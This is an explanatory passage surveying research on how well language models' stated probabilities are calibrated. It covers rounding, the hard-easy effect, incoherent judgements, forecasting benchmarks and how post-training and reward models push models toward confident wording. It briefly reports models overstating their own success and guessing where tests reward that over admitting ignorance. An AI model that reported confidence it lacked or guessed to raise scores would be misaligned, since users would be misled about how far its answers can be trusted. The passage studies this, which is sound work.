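That inference assumes that a model gives a word the same meaning when writing it as when reading it. To test this, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Those of the small open model Llama 3 8B differed by 27.7 points, worse than the 25 points expected from answering "50" every time.

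Older models were further from human readings on some words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people. The median probabilities they gave differed by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely", but not at all for "almost certain". GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of 17 expressions. Its choice of words also depended only loosely on the data. In one task it was given 20 measurements, 12 of them below 99, and chose a phrase for the chance that the next one would be below 99. GPT-4 was more consistent than random guessing on such tasks, but it often kept the same phrase when the chance increased from one question to the next.

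According to the studies that Petridis and colleagues review, some people read "possible" as close to 0% and others as close to 50%. The models' figure of 51% is close to the higher reading. Kejriwal (2026), in *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI*, suggests that models may average over conflicting uses of a word in their training text, but an average of these readings would fall between them. It looks more as if the models follow one common reading.

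Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found that models interpret another person's expression of uncertainty, such as "probably", as a higher probability when they believe the statement it describes than when they don't. People do this too, but to a much smaller degree. A list of isolated words can't show this effect. A model that summarises an expert's "probably" may therefore mix in its own opinion of the claim.

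### How much rounding costs

A model that copies people's habit of rounding loses little accuracy. If its unrounded probabilities are accurate and evenly spread over the scale, rounding to the nearest 10 points adds about 0.0008 to its Brier score. The increase is proportional to the square of the rounding step, so rounding to the nearest 5 adds about 0.0002.

Calibration suffers only at the two ends of the scale, where the rounding errors all point in the same direction. Every chance between 0% and 5% becomes 0%, so events with a forecast of 0% happen 2.5% of the time. At the other end, events with a forecast of 100% fail to happen 2.5% of the time. Each end contains 5% of the forecasts, which gives

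ECE = 2 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.0025

GPT-4's average ECE in the tests by Xiong and colleagues was about 70 times as large as the ECE from rounding alone, so rounding explains very little of the overconfidence in stated probabilities.

Rounding can still be a serious problem for rare events. Suppose one machine has a 0.1% chance of breaking down each day and another has a 4% chance, and a model rounds both to 0%. Over 30 days, if the days are independent, the first machine has a 3% chance of breaking down at least once and the second a 71% chance. Rounding 4% to 0% adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score for one day, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if an event with a forecast of 0% happens. The Health and Retirement Study found that many people give finer answers near the ends of the scale, so a model that imitates people faithfully might avoid some of these errors.

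### When imitation could produce good numbers

A model learns from many authors, and some of their errors may cancel out. Suppose the authors who discuss a question share a bias b, and each also makes an independent error with standard deviation s. The average of n authors' numbers then has an expected squared error of

b² + s² / n

With a shared bias of 10 points and individual errors of 20 points, one author has an expected squared error of 0.05. For the average of 100 authors it is 0.0104, nearly all of it from the shared bias. Averaging therefore helps when some people are too confident and others too cautious, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

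A base model that matches these authors gives each number a probability. One sampled reply therefore contains a single number rather than the authors' average, and its error is as large as a typical author's. The user would have to take the mean of the numbers from many replies, or weight each possible number by its probability, to get the average.

Which authors the model imitates also matters, so a prompt written in the style of careful forecasters should help. Describing the model as an expert may not be enough. Dynomight's prompt called GPT-4 a superforecaster, and its forecasts were still overconfident.

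Lin and colleagues changed the training text itself. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on different kinds of addition and subtraction problems, then trained it on about 10,000 examples in which its own answer was followed by its accuracy on that kind of problem. If it got 30% of one kind right, its answers to those problems were followed by "30%". GPT-3 was still being trained to reproduce text, but the percentages now matched its own accuracy, so reproducing them made it calibrated on these kinds of problems.

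One test of whether this carried over to unfamiliar problems used questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy on these was 65%, compared with 21% on the training questions, so it had to state higher probabilities to stay calibrated. Its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.22, better than the 0.37 for its answer probabilities and the 0.34 for a constant forecast. But they still differed from its accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too low.

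On multiplication and division, the stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.155, about the same as the constant forecast and worse than the 0.104 for answer probabilities. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to state useful probabilities about its own answers, but weaker evidence that the skill carries over to new tasks. In another version, the researchers put 50 examples in GPT-3's prompt instead of training the model further. When they used the expected value of its stated confidence, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after training.

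Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that several chat models could state fairly well-calibrated probabilities without special training. They compared the models' written numbers with answer probabilities, which they estimated by drawing ten replies to each question. GPT-4 had these calibration errors on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions:

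| Test | Answer probability | Stated probability, one guess | Stated probability, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

In the last column, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one it rated most probable. This improved GPT-4's calibration a great deal on the two tests where it had been poor. Tian and colleagues took the idea from research on people, whose overconfidence also shrinks when they consider alternatives.

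The remaining error on TruthfulQA would be expected if a model had absorbed misconceptions that many writers share. The error doesn't prove that this happened, because the answer probabilities were even worse on TruthfulQA and all of these models had been through post-training. Because of that post-training, the good result on TriviaQA doesn't show that a base model would write calibrated numbers.

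Tian and colleagues also let the models choose a phrase such as "almost certain" instead of a number. When they converted GPT-4's phrases to probabilities using the same survey of 123 people that Tang and colleagues used, the ECE on SciQ was 0.148. When they instead assigned each phrase the model's actual accuracy when it used that phrase, measured on separate questions, the ECE fell to 0.028. The phrases contained useful information about accuracy, but a reader who took them in their usual sense would have misjudged how accurate the model was.

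*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared 80 models and found that confidence expressed in words was better calibrated than stated numbers or token probabilities. The earlier *Just Ask for Calibration* had found numbers about as good as words or better. The 2025 paper also found that a well-calibrated model was not always good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

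### Forecasting events after the training cutoff

Trivia is an imperfect test of stated probabilities, because a model may have read both the answer and other people's opinions about it. Questions about events after the training cutoff are a better test, because no training text can report the outcome. Dynomight ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4, and forecasting systems have improved greatly since then.

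ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that GPT-4.5, then the best model, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026 the best systems had probably caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of the hypothesis that a system from the company Cassi AI was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The data are compatible with equal accuracy but don't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

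Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the newest systems are being compared with a baseline that has not been updated. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. The institute itself planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid this problem by comparing professionals and bots each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance (p = 0.935) and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points. Pooling many forecasts therefore doesn't guarantee a good one, and in this case the weaker bots may have made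 many of the same mistakes.

The bots in these contests usually consist of more than a language model that states a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the leading entrants as specialised systems built around language models, and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. It also warns that success on ordinary questions may not extend to conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

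These standings all measure accuracy and are a much weaker guide to calibration. The difference of 0.02 between the Brier scores of GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters could come from worse calibration or from worse resolution, which is the ability to tell which events will happen. If both had the same resolution and the superforecasters were perfectly calibrated, GPT-4.5's probabilities would be off by about 14 percentage points, the square root of 0.02. If both were equally well calibrated, the difference would come from GPT-4.5's worse resolution. Equal Brier scores would put some limit on miscalibration, since a badly calibrated system could match the superforecasters only by having better resolution.

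Direct evidence about the calibration of the newest systems is mostly anecdotal. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that AI agents, like human forecasters, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes apply probability incorrectly. This is an informed impression and does not include an error rate.

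Forecasters can also get a good score on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions by copying the current market price, which the benchmark supplies. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any had beaten the price by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, most (442) had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi AI's system and the median superforecaster came close.

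## Inheriting a human bias and merely resembling one

Language models often state probabilities that are too high, and so do people. This resemblance is the usual reason for thinking that models learned their overconfidence from human text. But when two students give the same wrong answer, one may have copied from the other, or the question may have misled them both. Four findings together would make a strong case that a model inherited a bias from its training text:

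1. The training text contains the bias. Laboratory results are only indirect evidence of this.
2. The base model has the bias before any post-training.
3. The bias changes when researchers change the text.
4. No simpler cause, such as noise in the model's estimates, would produce the same pattern.

The evidence that models inherited the habit of writing round percentages from human text is fairly good, because multiples of 5 and 10 are common in pretraining text and noise would not favour them. The evidence is weaker for overconfidence and inconsistent probabilities. The main studies tested post-trained models and compared them with results from experiments on people, but did not alter any training text, so they can show only how closely models resemble people and whether a simpler cause would explain the resemblance.

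### The hard-easy effect in eleven models

Michael and colleagues gave eleven post-trained models six sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% of their answers were right. But OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on a set of SAT reading questions, getting 98% right with an average confidence of 76%. GPT-4o was heavily overconfident on a set of law-school admission puzzles, getting 36% right with an average confidence of 86%.

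These question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from American life tables. If the model guesses 78 for a man who has reached 25, with a margin of 5 years, the researchers add up the chances that such a man dies at each age from 73 to 83. A narrower margin makes the question harder. The prompt states the margin, so the model has the information it needs to lower its confidence.

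The models lowered their confidence too little when the margin was narrower. With a margin of 1 year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Between these two margins, the actual probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46.

Five of the eleven were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were ordinary chat models, and they did much worse on LifeEval:

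| Measure | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and the probability of being right | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The hard-easy slope measures how quickly overconfidence grows as questions get harder. It is about 0 if confidence falls as fast as the probability of being right, and about 1 if confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. In the Oregon experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the volunteers' confidence changed about 37% as much as their accuracy, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.63. The chat models were therefore closer than the reasoning models to the volunteers, although the comparison is rough because the tasks were so different.

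Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to search the models' written reasoning for specific figures from the tables. Clear signs of them appeared in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models. Those two still had slopes of only 0.18 and 0.33, while five of the six chat models had slopes of 0.60 or more.

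DeepSeek built its chat model, V3, and its reasoning model, R1, from the same base model, but V3 had a slope of 0.78 and R1 had a slope of 0.05. Because the two share their pretraining text, that text alone cannot determine the size of the hard-easy effect.

### How noise produces the same pattern

Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to noise, meaning that confidence is an unreliable signal of accuracy. A made-up example shows how this works. Half the questions on a test are easy, and a forecaster has a 90% chance of getting each of them right. The other half are hard, and the chance is 50%. The forecaster gets only an impression of whether a question is easy or hard, and this impression is correct 75% of the time. Among the questions that seem easy, 75% are easy and 25% are hard, so the right level of confidence is

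0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

By the same reasoning, the right level for questions that seem hard is 60%. A forecaster who gives these two numbers is perfectly calibrated. But an experimenter who sorts the questions by their real difficulty will find what looks like a bias:

| Questions | Share rated 80% | Share rated 60% | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
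| Hard | 25% | 75% | 65% | 50% |

The forecaster is 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones. Its confidence differs by 10 points between the two groups and its accuracy by 40, so the hard-easy slope is 0.75, close to the chat models' 0.73. Any forecaster with unreliable impressions of difficulty would show this pattern, even one that had never read a human probability judgement.

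Noise here means errors that vary from question to question, which can happen even when the model's replies aren't random. Michael and colleagues set every model except o3 to choose the most probable token each time.

Noise does not explain all of the results, because the forecaster in the example is not overconfident over the whole test, while the chat models were overconfident by 14 points on LifeEval. Their confidence seems to have stayed near a usual level that was too high for this test. That level could come from human text, from raters who prefer confident answers during post-training, or from the easier questions that models more often receive. The choice of questions also affects the overall gap between 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. On a test with only the hard questions, even the perfectly calibrated forecaster in the example would appear 15 points overconfident.

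### Are models less sensitive to difficulty than people?

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. When GPT-4o gave its answer and confidence together, its ECE was 0.03 on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, and 0.49 on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right. Claude and Llama stated about the same confidence at every level of difficulty. They conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

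This is consistent with Michael and colleagues, who found a hard-easy effect like the one in people. Xu and colleagues also found underconfidence on easy tasks and overconfidence on hard ones. Low sensitivity to difficulty causes this pattern, because overconfidence grows when accuracy falls and confidence stays the same.

The two studies differ on how models compare with people, and neither settles the question. Michael and colleagues tested no people. Xu and colleagues took their human results from a 2008 paper by Don Moore, who also worked on LifeEval, and Paul Healy. The 2008 questions were not available, so the people and the models took different tests. Xu and colleagues also tested no reasoning models, whose confidence responded best to difficulty on LifeEval.

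Measured confidence also depends heavily on how the model is asked. Xu and colleagues also asked models how many of ten questions they could answer correctly, and collected the answers with a separate prompt. On a sample of 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o was 87% confident and 31% correct when it gave its answers and its confidence together. With separate prompts, it was 25% confident and 36% correct. Changing the prompt turned 56 points of overconfidence into 11 points of underconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed bias copied from people.

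Stereotypes are more likely to have been inherited from the training text. Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert, as a layman or as a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as an expert and lower confidence as a layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Claude and Llama also stated less confidence when answering as a woman than as a man, and less as someone aged 18–24 or over 55 than as someone in between. GPT-4o showed little difference between these groups.

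Random errors would not favour men over women, so stereotypes in the training text are a more plausible explanation than noise. However, Xu and colleagues did not examine that text, and post-training may have strengthened or weakened the effect. The difference between expert and layman may also come partly from the model following the instruction, because a real layman would probably be less sure about a physics question. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy arises because the model's answers remain as good as before.

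### Probabilities that do not add up

Probabilities can contradict each other even when nobody knows the true values. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then put the answers into sums that must equal zero. One of these sums is

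P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose a model's underlying estimates are 50% for rain, 20% for cold without rain and 70% for rain or cold. These are consistent, because 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0. Now suppose that every answer moves a fifth of the way towards 50% before the model states it. The answers become 50%, 26% and 66%, and the sum is 0.10. The size of the error depends on how many more terms the sum adds than it subtracts. If the chance of cold is 40% and the chance of rain and cold together is 20%, three such sums come out as follows:

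| Sum | Consistent answers | After the pull towards 50% |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10 |
| P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.34 + 0.26 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.20 |

People's average error is near zero when the sum adds as many terms as it subtracts. With two extra added terms, the error is about twice as large as with one. Zhu and Griffiths found a similar pattern in all four language models they tested, with smaller errors in the larger models.

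They also asked the models each question five times. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, as people's repeated answers do. This similarity is fairly weak evidence of a common cause, because the variance of answers between 0 and 1 with average m cannot exceed m × (1 − m), which is small when m is near 0 or 1.

Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian sampler. In this theory, a person who has to judge an event imagines N cases and counts the number k in which the event happens. The person then combines this count with a prior, an initial expectation that favours neither outcome, and answers

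(k + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, someone who imagines the event in five of eight cases answers 60% instead of 62.5%. If the person's underlying estimate is θ, the average answer over many such judgements is 0.8θ + 0.1, exactly the pull towards 50% in the table. The count also varies most when the event is about as likely as not, which produces the upside-down U. The standard deviation of the answers is about 14 points when θ is 50% and about 6 points when it is 5%.

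Zhu and Griffiths apply this to language models by arguing that next-token training makes a model approximate Bayesian inference, with the prompt as the evidence. Their derivation assumes that the order of the observations does not matter, which they concede may not strictly hold for tokens. If they are right, the inconsistency comes from the way a model makes predictions, so even a model trained on perfectly consistent text might show it. The Bayesian sampler is therefore an alternative to the theory that models copy this bias from people.

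Their data do not establish the Bayesian sampler either. According to an older theory, people draw imagined cases without any prior but misread some of them. If they misread 10%, the average answer is

0.9 × θ + 0.1 × (1 − θ) = 0.8θ + 0.1

This is the same formula. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the models' answers do not distinguish between the two theories, and that someone who answered 50% to every question would produce similar deviations.

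### Consistency in newer models

Newer models seem more consistent. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements violated the rules of probability, compared with 58.5% of people's.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a different rule, the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and its report has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless. The overall chance that the report is true must then be

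0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%

Potash gave the models records such as a source's past reports and asked for each of these probabilities separately. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answer differed by 1.5 percentage points from the probability its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. The least consistent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

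Potash also asked some of the questions in three different wordings, to separate lasting inconsistency from noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, while a large part of Gemini's remained. Noise therefore seems to account for much of GLM's inconsistency and less of Gemini's.

The direction of the errors is some evidence against inheritance. In the conjunction fallacy, people overrate the chance that several things are all true. On claims with several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than their other answers implied, while Gemini tended to give it a lower one. If the models had simply absorbed this error from similar human text, they should all err in the same direction. Differences in post-training could still have reversed the direction in one of them.

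Potash's results also make a strong pull towards 50% unlikely in these models. For some questions, the models gave separate probabilities for three possible causes of a fault. The pull in the earlier example would make the three add up to 110% instead of 100%, but Potash found that almost all checks of this kind passed. Potash does not directly replicate Zhu and Griffiths, whose questions were about future events and came without records to reason from. The comparison between models also uses only 90 questions.

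### Predicting and judging one's own success

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks. The chatbots sometimes did better. When predicting American football games, ChatGPT-3.5 expected to get 67.1% right and got 66.4%, while people were slightly underconfident. In a drawing game, 164 people tried to identify 20 sketches each, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times. All of them estimated their scores before and after the game, without learning which answers were right:

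| Player | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

The average gap between people's estimates and their actual scores fell from 2.95 sketches before the game to 2.36 after it, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel quotes Cash on a typical person who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15 and afterwards estimates about 16. In the drawing game, people adjusted much less than that on average.

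Cash and colleagues suggest that people adjust their confidence because they notice how much they struggled, and that chatbots have no such experience to draw on. Chatbots differ from people in failing to adjust, so imitation does not readily explain the failure.

Shared difficulty can explain another result that looks more like inheritance. ChatGPT and the human players were overconfident about the same drawings, with a correlation of 0.91, but they also found the same drawings hard, with a correlation of 0.87 between their accuracy on each word. Noisy confidence would make both overconfident about the hard drawings, so one would expect their overconfidence to correlate about this strongly even if ChatGPT had learned nothing about confidence from people.

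Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied how well models predict their own success at programming. Before attempting 1,140 short tasks, every model overestimated how many it would solve. In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them, and left the results of earlier jobs in the prompt. The models continued to predict success too often even after repeated failures, but some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to turn down more jobs and made more money.

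The third experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems that take many steps to fix. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, unlike on LifeEval. One likely reason is that a LifeEval prompt states what makes the question hard, while a model working on software has to detect its own mistakes.

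The third experiment is better evidence of a real bias than the hard-easy effect is, because noise in judging difficulty would not by itself make confidence rise during the work. Barkan and colleagues had no human comparison group, so the experiment does not show that the bias is human. People may publish more accounts of successful repairs than failed ones, which could teach a model to expect success, but the experiment did not test this.

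### Changing the training text

Some experiments test the causes more directly. In the census tests by Cruz and colleagues, base models, which have had no post-training, sometimes stated badly calibrated numbers, but the errors varied too much between models to suggest a single inherited bias. The Apple team compared base and post-trained models only on answer probabilities, not on written percentages.

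Lin and colleagues changed the training text, and GPT-3's stated probabilities became much more useful. This shows that training text can determine the percentages a model writes, but it doesn't show that ordinary human text had made GPT-3's too high.

To test inheritance directly, researchers could take two copies of one base model and train them further on two sets of passages that differ only in how well calibrated the percentages are. In the first set, 90% of the claims marked "90%" would be true, and in the second only 75%. The researchers would then ask both copies about unrelated subjects. Greater overconfidence in the copy trained on the second set would be strong evidence that models can inherit this bias. If both copies had the same hard-easy slope, that slope would probably have another cause, such as noise. Researchers would also have to measure how often the claims that people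 mark "90%" in real pretraining text are true, because the counts from the Pile don't include this.

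## How post-training changes confidence

Post-training, the training a chatbot gets after it has learned from human text, may make it overconfident. The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and used the probabilities of the answer letters A to D as the model's confidence. The base model was very well calibrated, and the post-trained model was much worse calibrated. Post-training doesn't seem to have reduced GPT-4's knowledge, because the two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams.

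Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same comparison on MMLU with six newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, which divides a text into messages from a user and an assistant. They also asked for confidence directly. For this they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, and took the probability of "True", a stated percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Averaged over the six models, the ECE was:

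| Measure of confidence | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letters | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training made calibration worse on every measure, and the chat format made it slightly worse still. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and by another 1.1 with the chat format.

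The table also shows that the base models already had some of the error found after post-training: less than a third of it with option letters, and about two thirds with stated percentages. Post-training therefore explains most of the miscalibration in answer probabilities on this test, but a smaller part of it in the percentages that models write.

The base models' poor result on percentages is some evidence for the inheritance theory, but the test exaggerates it. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that wrote 64% after every option would have an ECE of 0.39. A base model could get this result by copying percentages that usually follow correct answers, even if the training text contained no human overconfidence. Recent pretraining text also probably contains many replies from older chatbots, so even a base model may have picked up some effects of post-training.

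### Why rewards push probability onto one answer

Next-token training gives a model a reason to spread its probability over several answers, and training with rewards takes that reason away. Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model's favourite answer is right 70% of the time and its second choice is right the other 30%, and that the model can't tell these cases apart. A right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives its favourite with probability q, its expected reward is

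0.7q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, where the model always gives its top answer. It then assigns that answer a probability of 100% but is right 70% of the time. Under the next-token loss, the best value of q would be 0.7.

The change helps someone who reads a single reply, because a reply is right 70% of the time with q = 1, compared with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time with q = 0.7. After this training, the probability of an answer describes how often the model should give it, which is no longer the same as how likely the answer is to be true.

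Developers usually limit the effect by penalising the model for moving away from its starting distribution. With a standard penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the old odds between two answers by

e^(difference in expected reward / β)

In the example, the difference is 0.4. With β = 1, the favourite's probability rises from 70% to 78%, and with β = 0.1 it rises to 99%. How overconfident the model becomes therefore depends on β, which developers choose for other reasons. The same sharpening makes replies to the same prompt less varied.

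Many chatbots learn from preferences instead of an answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. In the usual method, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The reward model learns to score replies by minimizing a logarithmic loss. This loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model can represent disagreement among raters. If 70% of them prefer reply A to reply B, A's score should exceed B's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Calibration suffers in the next step, when developers train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores.

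*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper from Apple, compares three models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it trained on example answers with the next-token loss, and a version that had also been through direct preference optimisation. This last method trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. The preference-trained model was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, but the comparison covers only one model family, and the preference-trained model had also had the most training.

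Post-trained models were usually overconfident across the team's wider set of tests. When they wrote out their reasoning, however, they were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems.

Training on example answers can also harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study that identified this training and text generated by other models as main causes of miscalibration. This doesn't contradict the theory, because sets of example answers are much smaller than pretraining text. A model that sees them repeatedly may fit them too closely, as older image classifiers did with their training images.

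Sharpening can preserve the information in the original probabilities. In the example, the most likely answer stays the most likely, and anyone who knew β and the rewards could recover the 70%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct a post-trained model's confidence, without changing either model's parameters.

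### Rewards for confident wording

A model would learn to write "95%" instead of "70%" only if the reward depended on the wording, so the sharpening of answer probabilities doesn't explain that change. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for an effect of this kind in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They asked two pairs of models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Each pair consisted of a model trained on example answers and a version of it that had also had preference training. The models without preference training gave widely spread scores, while the preference-trained models mostly gave scores near the top of the scale.

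They then tested the reward models themselves on pairs of replies in which one was known to be better, adding a random confidence score to each reply. Given two copies of the same reply, the reward models consistently favoured the one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 over the one with a score of 0 to 3, whether the reply was good or bad. When the worse reply had the high score and the better reply the low one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than they had without the scores.

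This is strong evidence of a bias toward stated confidence, because identical replies can't differ in quality. The origin of the bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely contain confidence scores, so raters can't have taught the models this preference directly. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and it may have learned to associate high confidence with good answers from its pretraining text. It may also have applied what it learned from raters about hedging to confidence scores.

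The bias persists in more recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a sound reward model should rank a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All the reward models in its tests scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged ones.

This preference for confident replies could come from human raters, in which case part of the overconfidence that post-training adds would still be human in origin. The raters wouldn't need to be overconfident themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who struggle to judge a reply's content may judge it by its length instead. They might rely on a confident tone in the same way. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference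 data.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in replies that raters had chosen or rejected, to test whether raters favour certainty. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the rejected replies, so the raters were not rewarding certainty. They did mark down doubt, so a model that learns from their choices can become more assertive by dropping words like "maybe".

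Raters may have preferred replies without hedging because hedged replies were worse on average, since people tend to hedge when they don't know the answer. The counts can't distinguish this from a dislike of hedging itself. A reward model trained on such data could learn to penalise hedging even when the doubt is justified.

The same paper found that, in its tests, base models and models trained only on example answers used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and that this reversed only with preference training (RLHF). This counts against the idea that chatbots sound assertive because human writers do, since the models closest to human text were among those that hedged more.

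### Tests that reward guessing

A model can also mislead by answering when it should say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues trace this to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, with one point for each correct answer. Both answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time. On average, the guessing model scores 70 points with 30 wrong answers, while the abstaining model scores 60 with none. If the test also deducted one point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would average only 40.

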